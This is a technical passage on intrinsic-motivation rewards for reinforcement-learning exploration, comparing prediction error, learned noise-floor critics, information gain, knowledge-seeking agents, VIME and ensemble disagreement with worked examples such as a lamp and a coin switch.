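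Their experiments, with five seeds each, still gave encouraging results for the time. In MiniGrid, AMA explored almost as well with the noise action as without it, while an agent rewarded for plain prediction error hardly explored once it had that action. In *Mario* and *Space Invaders*, where the agents had no task reward, AMA did best when an action could fill the screen with random photographs. In *Mario*, it was also the only method that did not fail badly when static replaced the photographs. Without the noise, agents using inverse-dynamics features or random network distillation outperformed AMA, which predicted pixels.

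In *Bank Heist*, the randomly moving banks had trapped an agent that used inverse-dynamics features. Subtracting the predicted variance in the same feature space let the agent escape. The version that predicted pixels learned that the police leave the car alone if it never robs a bank, so it could drive around for very long episodes. Two of its five runs explored well, two explored extremely well, and one stopped exploring.

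AMA did less well in later tests. In the MountainCar experiment by Hou and colleagues, it covered 33.0% of the position-and-speed combinations without noise, the least of seven methods, and 13.2% with noise. Poor settings may explain these results, because AMA is sensitive to w and λ and Hou and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own method. That sensitivity is also a drawback, since a designer may have to choose w and λ without knowing what kind of noise the agent will meet.

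### Training a critic

Bhaskara and Wang's method, Curiosity-Critic, estimates the floor with a separate network called the critic. At each step:

1. The world model makes a prediction, and the agent computes its error on the observation.
2. The world model trains on the observation.
3. The agent computes the updated model's error on the same observation, and the critic trains to predict this error from the state and action.
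4. The reward is the error from step 1 minus the critic's new estimate.

The critic only has to predict the size of the error, which should be easier than predicting the observation itself. It can also generalise, so after several noisy transitions in one part of the world, it can predict noise in similar places nearby. Bhaskara and Wang argue that these advantages let it estimate the noise floor before the world model has finished learning.

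However, the critic trains on errors from just after an update, and these can differ from the final error in both directions. If the model still has much to learn, the error after one update is well above the floor. If the outcome is noise, the error is below the floor, because the model has just moved towards that particular outcome. The two switches show both effects after eight presses:

| | Lamp | Coin |
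|---|---|---|
| True noise floor | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Average surprisal after the update | 0.138 bits | 0.874 bits |
| Reward with the true floor | 0.152 bits | 0 bits |
| Average reward with a critic that fits its target exactly | 0.0145 bits | 0.1255 bits |

The last row equals same-sample progress, which gives a higher reward for the coin than for the lamp. A critic that predicted its target perfectly would smooth out the fluctuations in that reward but leave its average unchanged. Any further advantage of Curiosity-Critic must come from differences between a real critic's predictions and its target, such as those caused by averaging over earlier visits or similar places.

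Training the critic on errors from before the update would not solve the problem. The critic's estimate would approach the model's current average error, so the reward would average zero everywhere, including where there was a lot to learn. Lahlou and colleagues train an error predictor on observations that the main model has not yet used, and warn that training it on observations the model has already used generally leads to underestimating uncertainty. But their predictor estimates the total error, and they subtract a separate estimate of the noise from it.

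AMA has this difficulty too, because both methods try to infer future error from present error. For noise, the two errors are nearly equal, so the estimate can be accurate early. For something learnable, the present error is higher than the future error, and a network that fits the present error closely removes the reward along with the noise. Variance measured from repeated outcomes avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model.

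The reward in Hou and colleagues' Learning Progress Monitoring is a learned estimate of past error minus the current error, while Curiosity-Critic's is the current error minus a learned estimate of later error. As a model improves, an out-of-date estimate therefore raises the reward in Learning Progress Monitoring and lowers it in Curiosity-Critic.

The choice of error measure can also cause problems. Bhaskara and Wang use plain distance and replace negative rewards with zero, reasoning that the average current error can't be below the floor. That is true of squared error but not of distance. For the dial that shows 10 on 5% of presses and 0 on the rest, a model trained on squared error ends up predicting the average, 0.5, and misses by 0.95 on average. A model that always predicts 0 misses by only 0.5 on average, so its average reward is −0.45, even though training could still reduce its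 squared error.

### When the floor estimate is wrong

If the critic underestimates the floor somewhere, the reward there stays high and the agent keeps coming back. Each visit gives the critic another example, so its estimate tends to rise and the reward to fall until the agent leaves. Bhaskara and Wang describe this as a self-correcting loop. But the estimate rises only to the critic's target, which for noise is slightly below the true floor.

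The loop does not work when the floor is overestimated. If the critic predicts that a learnable place will be noisy, perhaps because neighbouring places are noisy, the reward there is zero or negative and the agent stays away. The critic then gets no new examples that could lower its estimate. Only random actions or a reward somewhere beyond that place will bring the agent back, much as random actions got Oudeyer and colleagues' simulated robot off its plateau.

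A model that predicts variance can also stop learning if it overestimates that variance. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained networks to fit a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and almost no noise. A network trained on squared error found the best fit within 100,000 updates, but one that also predicted the variance and was trained on surprisal still fit poorly after 10 million.

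This happens because the loss divides by v. The network first fits part of the wave and assigns a high variance to the rest. The high variance shrinks the training signal from the unfitted part, so training concentrates on what the network already predicts well. With the wave's numbers, a stretch where the network predicts only the average gets about 1/800 of the weight of a stretch it has fitted down to the noise. An agent rewarded for squared error minus predicted variance would receive no reward there on average, so it would have no reason to collect more data.

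Seitzer and colleagues found a similar pattern when a network predicted how a sliding object would move. The examples it had down-weighted as noisy were the most important, because they contained the physical interactions. To correct this, they multiplied each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance, which restores some of the lost training signal.

If a model has a permanent limit, we also have to decide whether the floor should be the error of the best possible predictor or the error that this particular model will end up with. Suppose two switches control a hallway light, which is on when exactly one of them is up. A model that can only add up the separate effects of the switches will never do better than a forecast of one half, with a surprisal of one bit. That whole bit is reducible if the floor is the best possible predictor's error, but none of it is if the floor is the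 model's own final error.

Bhaskara and Wang measure reducible error against the model's own final error. This steers the agent away from things its network can't learn, so it doesn't watch the hallway light forever. Lahlou and colleagues instead compare the model with the best possible predictor and count the model's limitations as epistemic uncertainty. They point out that what a neural network can represent in practice depends partly on its training data, so more data in a badly predicted area may remove an apparent limit. Bhaskara and Wang's choice is safer if the limit is permanent, but it can make the agent give up too soon if more data would have helped.

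### A grid that is half noise

In 2026, Bhaskara and Wang tested Curiosity-Critic on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell's pattern stays the same, and neighbouring cells have shifted copies of one another's patterns. In the right half, every visit produces a new random pattern. The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary and moves one cell at a time.

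The world model receives the cell's row and column and predicts its pixels. The policy keeps a running average of the reward in each cell and moves to the neighbour with the highest average, except that 30% of its moves are random. The methods differ only in their reward.

The table gives the distance between predicted and actual pixels in the learnable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five seeds, with standard deviations. Predicting 0.5 for every pixel would give a distance of 7.07. The last column shows how much of the final 5,000 steps the agent spent in the learnable half.

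| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Error minus the true floor | 1.736 ± 0.063 | 95.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic, neural critic | 1.858 ± 0.080 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, table of averages | 1.912 ± 0.070 | 32.0% |
| RND, given the position | 2.220 ± 0.109 | 52.8% |
| None (random walking) | 2.348 ± 0.377 | 42.6% |
| One-step, same-sample progress | 2.939 ± 0.398 | 32.2% |
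| Visit count | 5.588 ± 0.794 | 58.7% |
| RND, given the pixels | 6.842 ± 0.212 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.114 ± 0.147 | about 0% |

Prediction error left the model no better in the learnable half than guessing 0.5 for every pixel. With the neural critic, every seed did better than the best seed of random walking. Knowing the true floor also improved on random walking, and the critic achieved about 80% of that improvement. The critic was the fastest to bring the average error below 3, taking 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for RND given the position, 25,300 for the table of averages and 34,400 for one-step progress. The final errors of the two critics are too close to rank with five seeds.

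Time spent in the learnable half does not fully explain the agents' errors. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the visit-count agent's high error to the time it spent on noise, but in the final 5,000 steps it spent less time there than the random walker, whose error was less than half as large. The agent with the table of averages spent only a third of those steps in the learnable half and still had one of the lowest errors. Perhaps the order of visits matters, since the model trains once per step and may forget cells it has not trained on recently.

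Bhaskara and Wang chose a toy world so that any difference between methods would come from the reward. This makes the grid good evidence that a reward can be worse than none, as four were here, but weaker evidence about exploration. Random walking does well because the agent starts next to the learnable half and no walls block it. In a maze where the agent needed a long series of correct moves to reach something learnable, a random walker would do much worse, and so might a critic that had never received data from the far side.

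The grid also makes the floor easy to estimate. Whether a cell is noisy depends only on its column, which the critic receives as an input, so a visit to one noisy cell helps it estimate the floor for the 29 others in that column. The critic also has almost no variation to average out, because a prediction of 0.5 misses every random pixel by exactly 0.5, which makes the distance 7.07 on every visit. Its average estimate for the noisy half came within 5% of the true floor after 400 steps. A camera image with varying amounts of noise, some of it mixed with things the model could learn, would be a much harder test, and Bhaskara and Wang leave such settings to future work.

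## Information gain as a reward

An agent rewarded for reducible error has to estimate how much of its error is noise. Information gain avoids that estimate because it measures the change in the agent's beliefs instead of its prediction error. Even a very surprising outcome earns almost no reward if it barely changes those beliefs.

Let θ stand for whatever the agent does not know about the forward model. For a switch, θ is the probability of light. Write p(θ) for the agent's belief before it acts and p(θ | s′) for its belief after it has seen the next state. The information gain is the divergence of the new belief from the old one:

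r = D( p(θ | s′) ‖ p(θ) ) = ∫ p(θ | s′) log [p(θ | s′) / p(θ)] dθ

Bayes' rule gives the new belief as p(θ | s′) = p(θ) · p(s′ | θ) / p̂(s′). The denominator p̂(s′) is the probability the agent gave s′ in advance, which is the average of p(s′ | θ) over all possible values of θ, weighted by how plausible the agent finds each one. If every plausible value of θ gives s′ the same probability, the belief does not change and the reward is zero, even if that probability is one in a million.

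The measure is older than reinforcement learning. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) derived it from Shannon's information theory for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. Storck and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning in 1995, with agents that look for sequences of actions with a high expected gain. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) worked out what an ideal planner would do. Many papers call the measure "Bayesian surprise", which is easily confused with surprisal.

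### The expected gain

Before acting, the agent does not know which s′ will arrive, so it averages the gain over its own forecast:

E[r] = Σ p̂(s′) ∫ p(θ | s′) log [p(θ | s′) / p(θ)] dθ

The product p̂(s′) · p(θ | s′) is the joint probability p(s′, θ). Substituting it, and multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by p̂(s′), gives

E[r] = Σ ∫ p(s′, θ) log [p(s′, θ) / (p̂(s′) p(θ))] dθ = I(s′; θ)

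This is the definition of the mutual information between the next state and the parameters. It measures how much knowing one would tell the agent about the other, and it is zero if the two are independent. By Bayes' rule, the fraction inside the logarithm also equals p(s′ | θ) / p̂(s′). Splitting that logarithm in two leaves a difference of entropies:

E[r] = H(p̂) − E_θ[ H( p(s′ | θ) ) ]

The first term is the entropy of the forecast, which includes every kind of uncertainty. The second is the entropy that would remain, on average, if the agent knew θ. As far as the agent can judge, subtracting the second term removes the aleatoric uncertainty and leaves the epistemic uncertainty.

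The formula gives different expected gains for the coin known to be fair and the coin whose bias could be anything. The forecast for the first toss has an entropy of one bit for both coins. For the fair coin, the second term is also one bit, so the expected gain is zero from the first toss. For the other coin, the second term is 0.721 bits, because many of its possible biases would make it fairly predictable, and the expected gain from the first toss is 0.279 bits.

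This quantity is also the average divergence of each candidate's forecast, p(s′ | θ), from the combined forecast p̂. If the candidates all agree, there is nothing to learn from the outcome. Ensemble methods use this form to estimate information gain.

### Four quantities with one name

Papers use "information gain", or a similar term, for at least four quantities. The table gives each quantity in bits for the two switches, assuming each switch has been pressed eight times and the ninth press produces light.

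| | Lamp | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Realised gain: new belief about θ against the old one | 0.008 | 0.069 |
| Expected gain: the average of the above over the agent's forecast | 0.061 | 0.069 |
| Change in the forecast: new p̂ against old p̂ | 0.0007 | 0.006 |
| Divergence of the forecast from the true probabilities | 0.152 | 0 |

Only the divergence from the truth gives the lamp a higher reward. This divergence is the part of surprisal that learning can reduce. Achiam and Sastry wanted to use it as a reward but could only approximate it. They noted that it resembles Bayesian surprise, but it compares the model with the world rather than with an earlier belief.

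For the coin, the realised and expected gains are equal, because the agent would learn equally much from "on" and "off". For the lamp, the expected gain is about eight times the realised gain. The agent gives the lamp a 10% chance of staying dark, which would bring 0.54 bits, so this outcome contributes 0.054 of the 0.061 bits expected. The agent never gets those 0.054 bits, because its beliefs are wrong and the real lamp never stays dark.

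The agent can compute the realised gain only after it has seen the outcome and updated its belief, but a planner needs to compare actions before acting. The realised gain is also erratic. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) compared several measures of surprise on simulated patterns of exploration and found that the single-observation Bayesian measure often spiked for no clear reason.

Some papers, including *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the gain as the decrease in the entropy of the belief. On average this equals the divergence, but for a single observation it can have the opposite sign. If the lamp stayed dark on the ninth press, the agent would become less certain, and the entropy of its belief would rise by 0.62 bits. A reward based on the decrease in entropy would therefore be negative for the most informative outcome, while a reward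 based on the divergence would be 0.54 bits.

The change in the forecast concerns what the agent expects to see next rather than what it believes about θ. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) distinguishes Lindley's information about a parameter from a similar measure for predictions. Storck and colleagues' reward for changes in estimated probabilities is of the predictive kind. The change in the forecast can never exceed the realised gain, because the forecast depends on the belief only through an average. If the coin lands "on" and then "off", the agent's forecast moves from 1/2 to 6/11 and back to 1/2, but its belief about θ becomes slightly narrower.

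A set of worked exercises from the Swiss university EPFL shows how closely this version is related to prediction error. EPFL's *Intrinsically motivated exploration* measures the change by adding up the absolute differences between the new and old probabilities. If the agent keeps counts, including any it started with, and these add up to n, the result is

r = 2 · (1 − p̂(s′)) / (n + 1)

The factor 1 − p̂(s′) is a kind of prediction error, so the reward is prediction error multiplied by a number that shrinks with experience. If the model had a fixed learning rate, that number would not shrink, and the reward would again be same-sample progress, which attracts the agent to noise.

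### Why the coin loses its hold

An agent rewarded for information gain still prefers the coin after eight presses, which is reasonable because it is less sure of the coin's θ than of the lamp's. With more presses, the information gain from the coin shrinks toward zero as the agent learns θ, whereas the prediction error stays high because the flips remain random.

After n presses of the coin switch, the expected information gain is about 1/(2n) nats, and the change in the forecast, measured as a divergence, is about 1/(2n²) nats. The table shows the decay in bits, assuming the agent has pressed each switch equally often and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often.

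| Presses of each switch | Coin, surprisal | Coin, expected gain | Lamp, expected gain | Coin, change in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.069 | 0.061 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0070 | 0.0060 | 0.00007 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00072 | 0.00061 | 0.0000007 |

An agent that always presses the switch with the higher expected gain will press the coin's switch twice more. The coin's expected gain is then 0.058 bits, whatever the two results were, and the agent returns to the lamp. In the long run, this agent presses the coin's switch about 54% of the time, because its choices keep the two expected gains roughly equal, and after n presses of a switch the expected gain is about 0.42/n nats for the lamp and 0.5/n nats for the coin. An agent rewarded for surprisal never returns to the lamp.

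Realised gain rewards the lamp much less fairly. After n presses, a lamp that always lights yields only about 1/(2n²) nats per press, while the coin yields about 1/(2n). Starting from eight presses of each, the agent would have to press the coin roughly 80 more times before its reward fell to the lamp's. To keep the two rewards equal, the agent must press the coin about n² times for n presses of the lamp, or 10,000 times for 100. An algorithm that learns from rewards it has received, as most do, therefore stays biased towards noise for a long time. The bias slows the agent down but does not trap it permanently, because the coin's reward keeps falling.

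An agent rewarded for information gain can get little reward from noise. Before its first press of an unknown switch, it expects to gain about 4.4 bits in total from a thousand presses and about 9.4 bits from a million. An agent rewarded for surprisal would get at least a thousand bits from a thousand flips of a fair coin, and at least a million bits from a million flips.

Sun and colleagues prove a limit that covers any number of outcomes. Suppose an action can lead to S different states, and the agent keeps a count for each, starting from some positive number (a Dirichlet prior, the many-outcome version of the Beta). If the counts add up to n, then

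expected gain < (S − 1) / (2n) nats

For a television with 30 channels and a starting count of one for each, the expected information gain after a thousand presses is at most about 0.02 bits, compared with 4.9 bits of surprisal. This limit holds for every sequence of observations, even those the environment could never produce, so no arrangement of noise can exceed it.

### Planning for information

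An agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected gain is greedy, and it can miss better opportunities farther away. Suppose ten untried switches lie at the end of a corridor five steps long, and the agent already knows exactly how the corridor works. Each step along the corridor has an expected gain of zero, while the lamp and the coin always offer a small positive expected gain, so the greedy agent never leaves them. Over the next fifteen steps, staying would yield at most 1.03 bits, but walking to the new switches and trying each once would yield 2.79 bits.

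Sun and colleagues define the value of an action a, with τ steps left, as

q_τ(a) = g(a) + E[ max q_{τ−1}(a′) ]

where g(a) is the expected gain of the action itself. The second term is the most the agent can expect to gain afterwards, with beliefs that already include the outcome of a. Working backwards from the last step gives the policy with the highest total expected gain.

This has the form of ordinary reinforcement learning with g as the reward, but the realised gains from successive observations need not add up to the gain over the whole sequence. Suppose the coin lands "on" and then "off". The realised gains are 0.069 and 0.075 bits, for a total of 0.143 bits (summed before rounding). Yet the belief after both tosses lies only 0.012 bits from the belief before them, because the second toss undid most of the first one's effect.

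The one-step gains add up to the distance from the starting belief only in expectation. After the first "on", another "on" would put the agent's belief 0.230 bits from where it began, and an "off" would put it 0.012 bits away. Weighted by their probabilities, these distances average 0.131 bits, which equals the first gain plus the expected second gain. Sun and colleagues conclude that gains behave like additive rewards only while the agent is planning ahead. In a simulation with a thousand draws from three possible outcomes, the sum of the one-step gains kept rising while the distance from the starting belief went up and down, and the gap between them grew large.

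Exact planning also takes a lot of computation. The number of possible futures is the number of actions times the number of outcomes, raised to the power τ. With two switches and two outcomes each, looking fifteen presses ahead means considering over a billion. Sun and colleagues propose a shortcut in which the agent treats its current beliefs as true and fixed, solves the resulting ordinary decision problem, takes one step, updates its beliefs and solves again. The shortcut overvalues repetition. It values ten more presses of the coin at 0.69 bits, although the gain would shrink along the way and the true total is about 0.5. The error matters less as data accumulate. It is at most a constant divided by c², where c is the smallest count the agent has for any action in any state. If the agent can reach every state from every other, the exact and approximate values converge.

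Sun and colleagues tested the shortcut in a world of 60 states. Two clusters of five states, where actions had random effects, stood at either end of a predictable corridor of 50. They compared four agents over 4,000 steps:

- An agent acting at random had trouble getting through the corridor.
- A Q-learning agent rewarded with the realised gain stayed in the first cluster. The corridor was so predictable that its reward fell to almost nothing after a few tries, well before the agent could learn that the corridor led somewhere.
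- A greedy agent moved back and forth between the clusters.
- The planning agent did too, and gathered information clearly faster than the others, above all early on.

The Q-learning agent's failure is the most useful result because the agent had the right reward and still explored badly. A single typical run in one small world can't show how large the advantage of planning usually is, and the greedy agent managed the corridor without planning.

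An agent planning over an infinite future cannot compare two plans by their total information gain if both totals are infinite. This can happen even with a coin of unknown bias, because the total gain grows as the logarithm of the number of flips. Discounting usually solves the problem, though Sun and colleagues construct a world with ever larger slot machines in which it fails. If the agent considers only countably many possible worlds, its expected total gain is finite even without discounting, as long as its initial belief has finite entropy. For example, an agent that considers eight worlds equally likely can expect to gain at most three bits, however long it lives.

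### Does the reward always vanish?

The decay of the coin's reward follows from a simple model with counts. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from 2025, extends the result to unknown functions. It assumes that the next state is

s′ = f(s, a) + ε

where f can be arbitrarily complicated and ε is Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² everywhere. Two further conditions concern the agent's beliefs. The prior must give some weight to models arbitrarily close to the true one, and statistical tests must exist that can tell the truth from more distant models with a rapidly falling rate of error. The proof then has three steps:

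1. By a theorem that Lorraine Schwartz published in 1965, the belief concentrates on the true model as the number of observations n grows.
2. Once the belief is concentrated on a single point, another observation cannot move it.
3. The information gain therefore converges to zero, and the value of any policy with the bonus converges to its value without it.

The second step is not rigorous for a continuous θ. The proof subtracts the entropy of one fully concentrated belief from that of another and sets the difference to zero, but both entropies are minus infinity, so the difference is undefined. Concentration alone also doesn't guarantee that information gain goes to zero. If a machine endlessly reveals the binary digits of an unknown number, one at a time, the agent's belief concentrates on the number, but every new digit still provides one full bit of information.

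The machine is outside the paper's setting because its readings contain no noise, and with noise the conclusion can be rescued. Suppose the agent's belief about f(s, a) is a bell curve with variance v. The forecast then has variance v + σ², and the difference of entropies is

expected gain about f = ½ log(1 + v/σ²)

As the agent learns, v goes to zero while σ² stays constant, so the gain also goes to zero. Noise lowers the reward too. If the robot's estimate of the ball's average roll has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, a push is worth 0.5 bits when the rolls themselves have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, but only 0.076 bits when theirs is 3 centimetres. Prediction error would instead give the higher reward to the noisier rolls.

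The reward can take a long time to vanish. For one common family of beliefs about smooth functions, the paper derives a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of data points, d is the number of input dimensions and α measures how smooth the function is. With α = 2 and two dimensions, halving the reward takes 8 times as much data. With ten dimensions, it takes 128 times as much. The rate applies to data collected without regard to what is informative, so a curious agent might need less.

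**The wrong kind of model.** Suppose the coin's light alternates between on and off. Eight presses would still give four of each, and an agent that assumes a fixed θ would hold the same belief as before. Its reward would fall as 1/(2n), so it would soon have little incentive to keep pressing, although a model that used the last result could predict every press. The reward vanishes as the agent's estimate of θ settles, even though its model of the device is wrong.

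A wrong model can also prolong the reward. Suppose the agent considers only two values of θ, 0.3 and 0.7, and the coin is fair, so the true value is equally far from both. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, the agent again considers both values equally likely, and it gains 0.119 bits from the next toss. This keeps happening forever, though more and more rarely. The average reward falls as 1/√n, and around the thousandth toss it is still about 0.008 bits, ten times what an agent that considers every θ would receive.

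**A changing world.** Suppose someone rewires the coin after a thousand presses so that it always lights. The agent's forecast is now wrong by a full bit, but each new press is one result among a thousand, so its gain is less than 0.001 bits. After another thousand presses, the forecast has only reached 0.75. Sun and colleagues' limit holds for any data, so it protects the agent from noise but also makes it insensitive to change. The designer can let old counts fade, but then the reward never vanishes. If the agent in effect remembers the last hundred presses, an ordinary coin will yield about 0.007 bits per press for as long as the agent keeps pressing.

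The proof requires only that the prior give the truth some weight, however small, so even a bad prior can satisfy it. For example, an agent might start with Beta(500,500) for every switch, as if it had already seen a thousand evenly split results. Its first press of a new switch then has an expected gain of 0.0007 bits instead of 0.279, so it starts with almost no curiosity.

A prior can also be too flexible. Suppose an agent watches static on a screen of 200 black or white pixels and keeps a separate count for each of the 2²⁰⁰ possible pictures, with every count starting at one. By the formula behind Sun and colleagues' limit, each frame has an expected gain of about 0.61 bits, and that figure would barely fall over a lifetime of watching. If the agent instead learned one probability per pixel, the expected gain would fall to about 0.14 bits per frame after a thousand frames. Information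 gain therefore avoids the noisy-television problem only if the agent's model can learn to treat new pictures as more of the same noise.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

The theory of universal artificial intelligence uses the broadest prior, which covers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives simpler ones more weight. Its central agent, AIXI, chooses actions to maximise a reward supplied from outside. Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* removes this external reward and makes knowledge the agent's only goal. No computer could run such an agent exactly, but the definitions make it possible to prove what a perfect learner would do.

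They also show how much depends on the choice of measure. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out two. Let w(ν) be the weight the agent gives to environment ν, and ξ the forecast that averages over all of them. An entropy-seeking agent maximises the expected surprisal of its future observations under ξ. An information-seeking agent maximises the average divergence of the candidates from the mixture:

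Σ w(ν) · D(ν ‖ ξ)

The identity derived earlier connects the two, with environments in the place of θ:

entropy of ξ = information gain + Σ w(ν) · entropy of ν

If every candidate is deterministic, the last term is zero and the two agents have the same objective. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that both eventually act optimally in all deterministic computable environments. If some candidates are random, the last term rewards the entropy-seeking agent for randomness that it already expects. Orseau acknowledged this fault in his first agent in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). He explained that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could call this a form of self-delusion.

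Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, replaced entropy with divergence. They proved that the new agent, KL-KSA, does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. An agent that values only knowledge has a reason to avoid a trap, because once inside it could not investigate anything outside. They also proved that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes. Agents that maximise an ordinary reward often learn to predict only the consequences of their own policy, because they have no reason to test actions they believe are worse.

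This explains why the divergence-seeking agent in *AIXIjs* left the noisy tile at once. All the environments it considered had the same probabilities for the tile, so no pattern on it could be evidence for one environment over another. The coin is a harder case because the agent has to learn that θ is one half before it can disregard the tosses. Noise gives no reward from the start if the agent already knows its probabilities, but a reward of 1/(2n) if it has to learn them.

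An agent that seeks entropy can choose an uninformative action even when it isn't watching noise. In an example from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the agent knows it is in one of two equally likely worlds. Action α ends the world with probability 0.9, and otherwise shows 0 in the first world and 1 in the second. Action β ends either world with probability 0.5, and otherwise shows 0. The entropy-seeking value, which leaves out the case where the world ends, is 0.432 for α and 0.5 for β, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing about which world it is in. The expected information gain is 0.1 bits for α and zero for β.

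Pure knowledge-seeking agents never use what they learn to pursue a task. Lattimore's BayesExp combines such an agent with one that seeks the task's reward. At each decision, it calculates the most information it could expect to gain within its effective horizon. If that exceeds a threshold, it follows the information-seeking policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise, it takes one step towards the task's reward. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so smaller and smaller expected gains are enough to trigger exploration. Unlike an agent with a weighted bonus, BayesExp doesn't need to put information and reward on the same scale, but its designer must still choose how fast the threshold falls.

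## Estimating information gain with neural networks

For the lamp and the coin, information gain could be exact because updating a belief about a switch only requires counting. A neural network has no such shortcut. To update its belief about the network's weights θ, the agent has to divide by the probability it gave the observation in advance:

p̂(s′) = ∫ p(s′ | θ) p(θ) dθ

This integral covers every possible setting of every weight. One of the smallest networks in *VIME* predicts how a car moves in a valley and has more than 200 weights. Trying just ten values for each would mean evaluating more than 10²⁰⁰ networks, and networks that predict images have millions of weights.

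Practical methods replace the exact belief about the network's weights with something simpler. VIME represents the belief about each weight as a separate Gaussian distribution. Ensemble methods train several networks and measure how much their predictions disagree. A third group of methods tracks beliefs about a hidden state instead of the weights.

### A bell curve for every weight

VIME stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight and treats the weights as independent. Write φ for all these numbers and q(θ; φ) for the resulting belief. The agent fits φ by maximising

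E_q[log p(data | θ)] − D( q(θ; φ) ‖ p(θ) )

The first term favours weights that predict the data well, and the second keeps the belief close to the prior. The procedure is:

1. The agent acts and stores the transition in a pool of recent experience.
2. It calculates φ′, the belief it would hold after learning from that transition, with a single optimisation step.
3. It computes the reward D( q(θ; φ′) ‖ q(θ; φ) ), divides it by the median of earlier rewards, and adds it to the task reward with a fixed weight.
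4. It discards φ′. The belief itself changes only at regular intervals, when the agent trains on random samples from the pool.

A model with a single weight shows what this rewards. Let the weight be the predicted distance that a ball rolls. The agent's belief has mean m and variance v, and the rolls themselves have variance σ². If we ignore the change in the belief's width, a roll of x gives a reward of about

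r ≈ ½λ² · v(x − m)² / σ⁴

where λ is the step size. This is the squared prediction error multiplied by the agent's remaining uncertainty, v. Once m is accurate, the squared error averages σ², so the reward averages ½λ²v/σ². With λ = 1, this matches the exact expected gain when v is small, and it vanishes as the agent learns.

Dividing by the median can undo that. If an agent only presses the coin's switch, the gain from each press shrinks, but so does the median, and the agent keeps receiving a reward of about 1 per press. *VIME* defends the division by arguing that the gains stop varying once the model has learned everything. But the relative difference between the two switches keeps growing, since after n presses of each, the coin's realised gain is about n times the lamp's.

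Treating the weights as independent also distorts the belief. Data may determine the sum of two weights while leaving each one uncertain. Independent bell curves cannot represent this, and VIME's fitting method makes both curves too narrow, so the agent underestimates its uncertainty about each weight.

*VIME* reports tests on simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. In three of them, the agent received a reward only for reaching a distant goal, such as getting a car out of a valley or making a simulated cheetah run forward five units. Agents that explored by randomly varying their actions almost never reached the goal, and agents given a bonus for squared prediction error also did badly, while VIME's agent reached it in most cases. In a harder task, a two-link swimming robot had to collect apples and avoid bombs, and VIME's agent learned coordinated movements before it had received any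 reward. These results show that the approximation is good enough to guide exploration, but the tasks did not include a source of noise that could trap the agent.

### Disagreement among several models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five forward models instead of one. Each starts from different random weights and trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience, drawn with replacement, a procedure known as bootstrapping. If f_k(s, a) is the prediction of model k and f̄(s, a) is the average prediction of all K models, the reward is their variance:

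r = (1/K) Σ ‖f_k(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

In an unfamiliar place, the models have no data to make them agree. As data accumulate, their predictions should all approach the average outcome, even if individual outcomes remain random. The variance between the predictions then falls to zero while the prediction error stays high.

The formula does not contain s′, so the agent can calculate the reward before it acts. Because the reward is also a smooth function of the action, the agent can improve its policy by following the gradient through the models instead of by trial and error. Pathak and colleagues used this method on a real robot arm with about 1.6 million possible pushes and grasps. After 700 interactions, 67% of the arm's actions touched objects it had never seen, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent rewarded for prediction error. The last comparison does not isolate the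 effect of the reward, because that agent also used a different learning method, trial and error.

The tests with noise are more informative. In a test with handwritten digits like the one Hou and colleagues used, disagreement fell almost to zero for both the predictable transition and the random one, while prediction error stayed higher for the random one. In Burda and colleagues' maze, disagreement did about as well as prediction error when there was no television and better when there was one. It also did better on Atari games in which the controller repeated the previous action half the time.

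Pathak and colleagues also tried rewarding the variance of the models' errors, which worked much worse. If two models are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, their errors have no variance even though their predictions are far apart.

### How noise inflates disagreement

Disagreement about pure noise does vanish eventually, but it starts in proportion to the noise. Suppose the robot has pushed a ball n times and each model predicts the average of its own bootstrap sample. If the n recorded distances have variance s², the average of a bootstrap sample has variance s²/n. The recorded variance s² is itself σ²(n − 1)/n on average, so the expected disagreement in a large ensemble is

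σ²(n − 1)/n² ≈ σ²/n

The next table compares two balls whose rolls have standard deviations of 3 and 30 centimetres. The last column gives the exact expected information gain for an agent that starts with no idea of the average.

| Pushes of each ball | Disagreement, σ = 3 | Disagreement, σ = 30 | Expected gain, either ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 81 | 0.069 bits |
| 100 | 0.089 | 8.9 | 0.0072 bits |
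| 1,000 | 0.0090 | 0.90 | 0.00072 bits |

The disagreement about the noisier ball is always a hundred times as large, even though another push of either ball is equally informative. The exact gain depends on v/σ², the agent's uncertainty relative to the noise, whereas the ensemble's variance estimates only v. Suppose the robot finds a new toy that moves predictably, and its models disagree about the toy with a variance of 1. If the robot always chooses the object with the larger disagreement, it will push the noisier ball about 900 times before it tries the toy.

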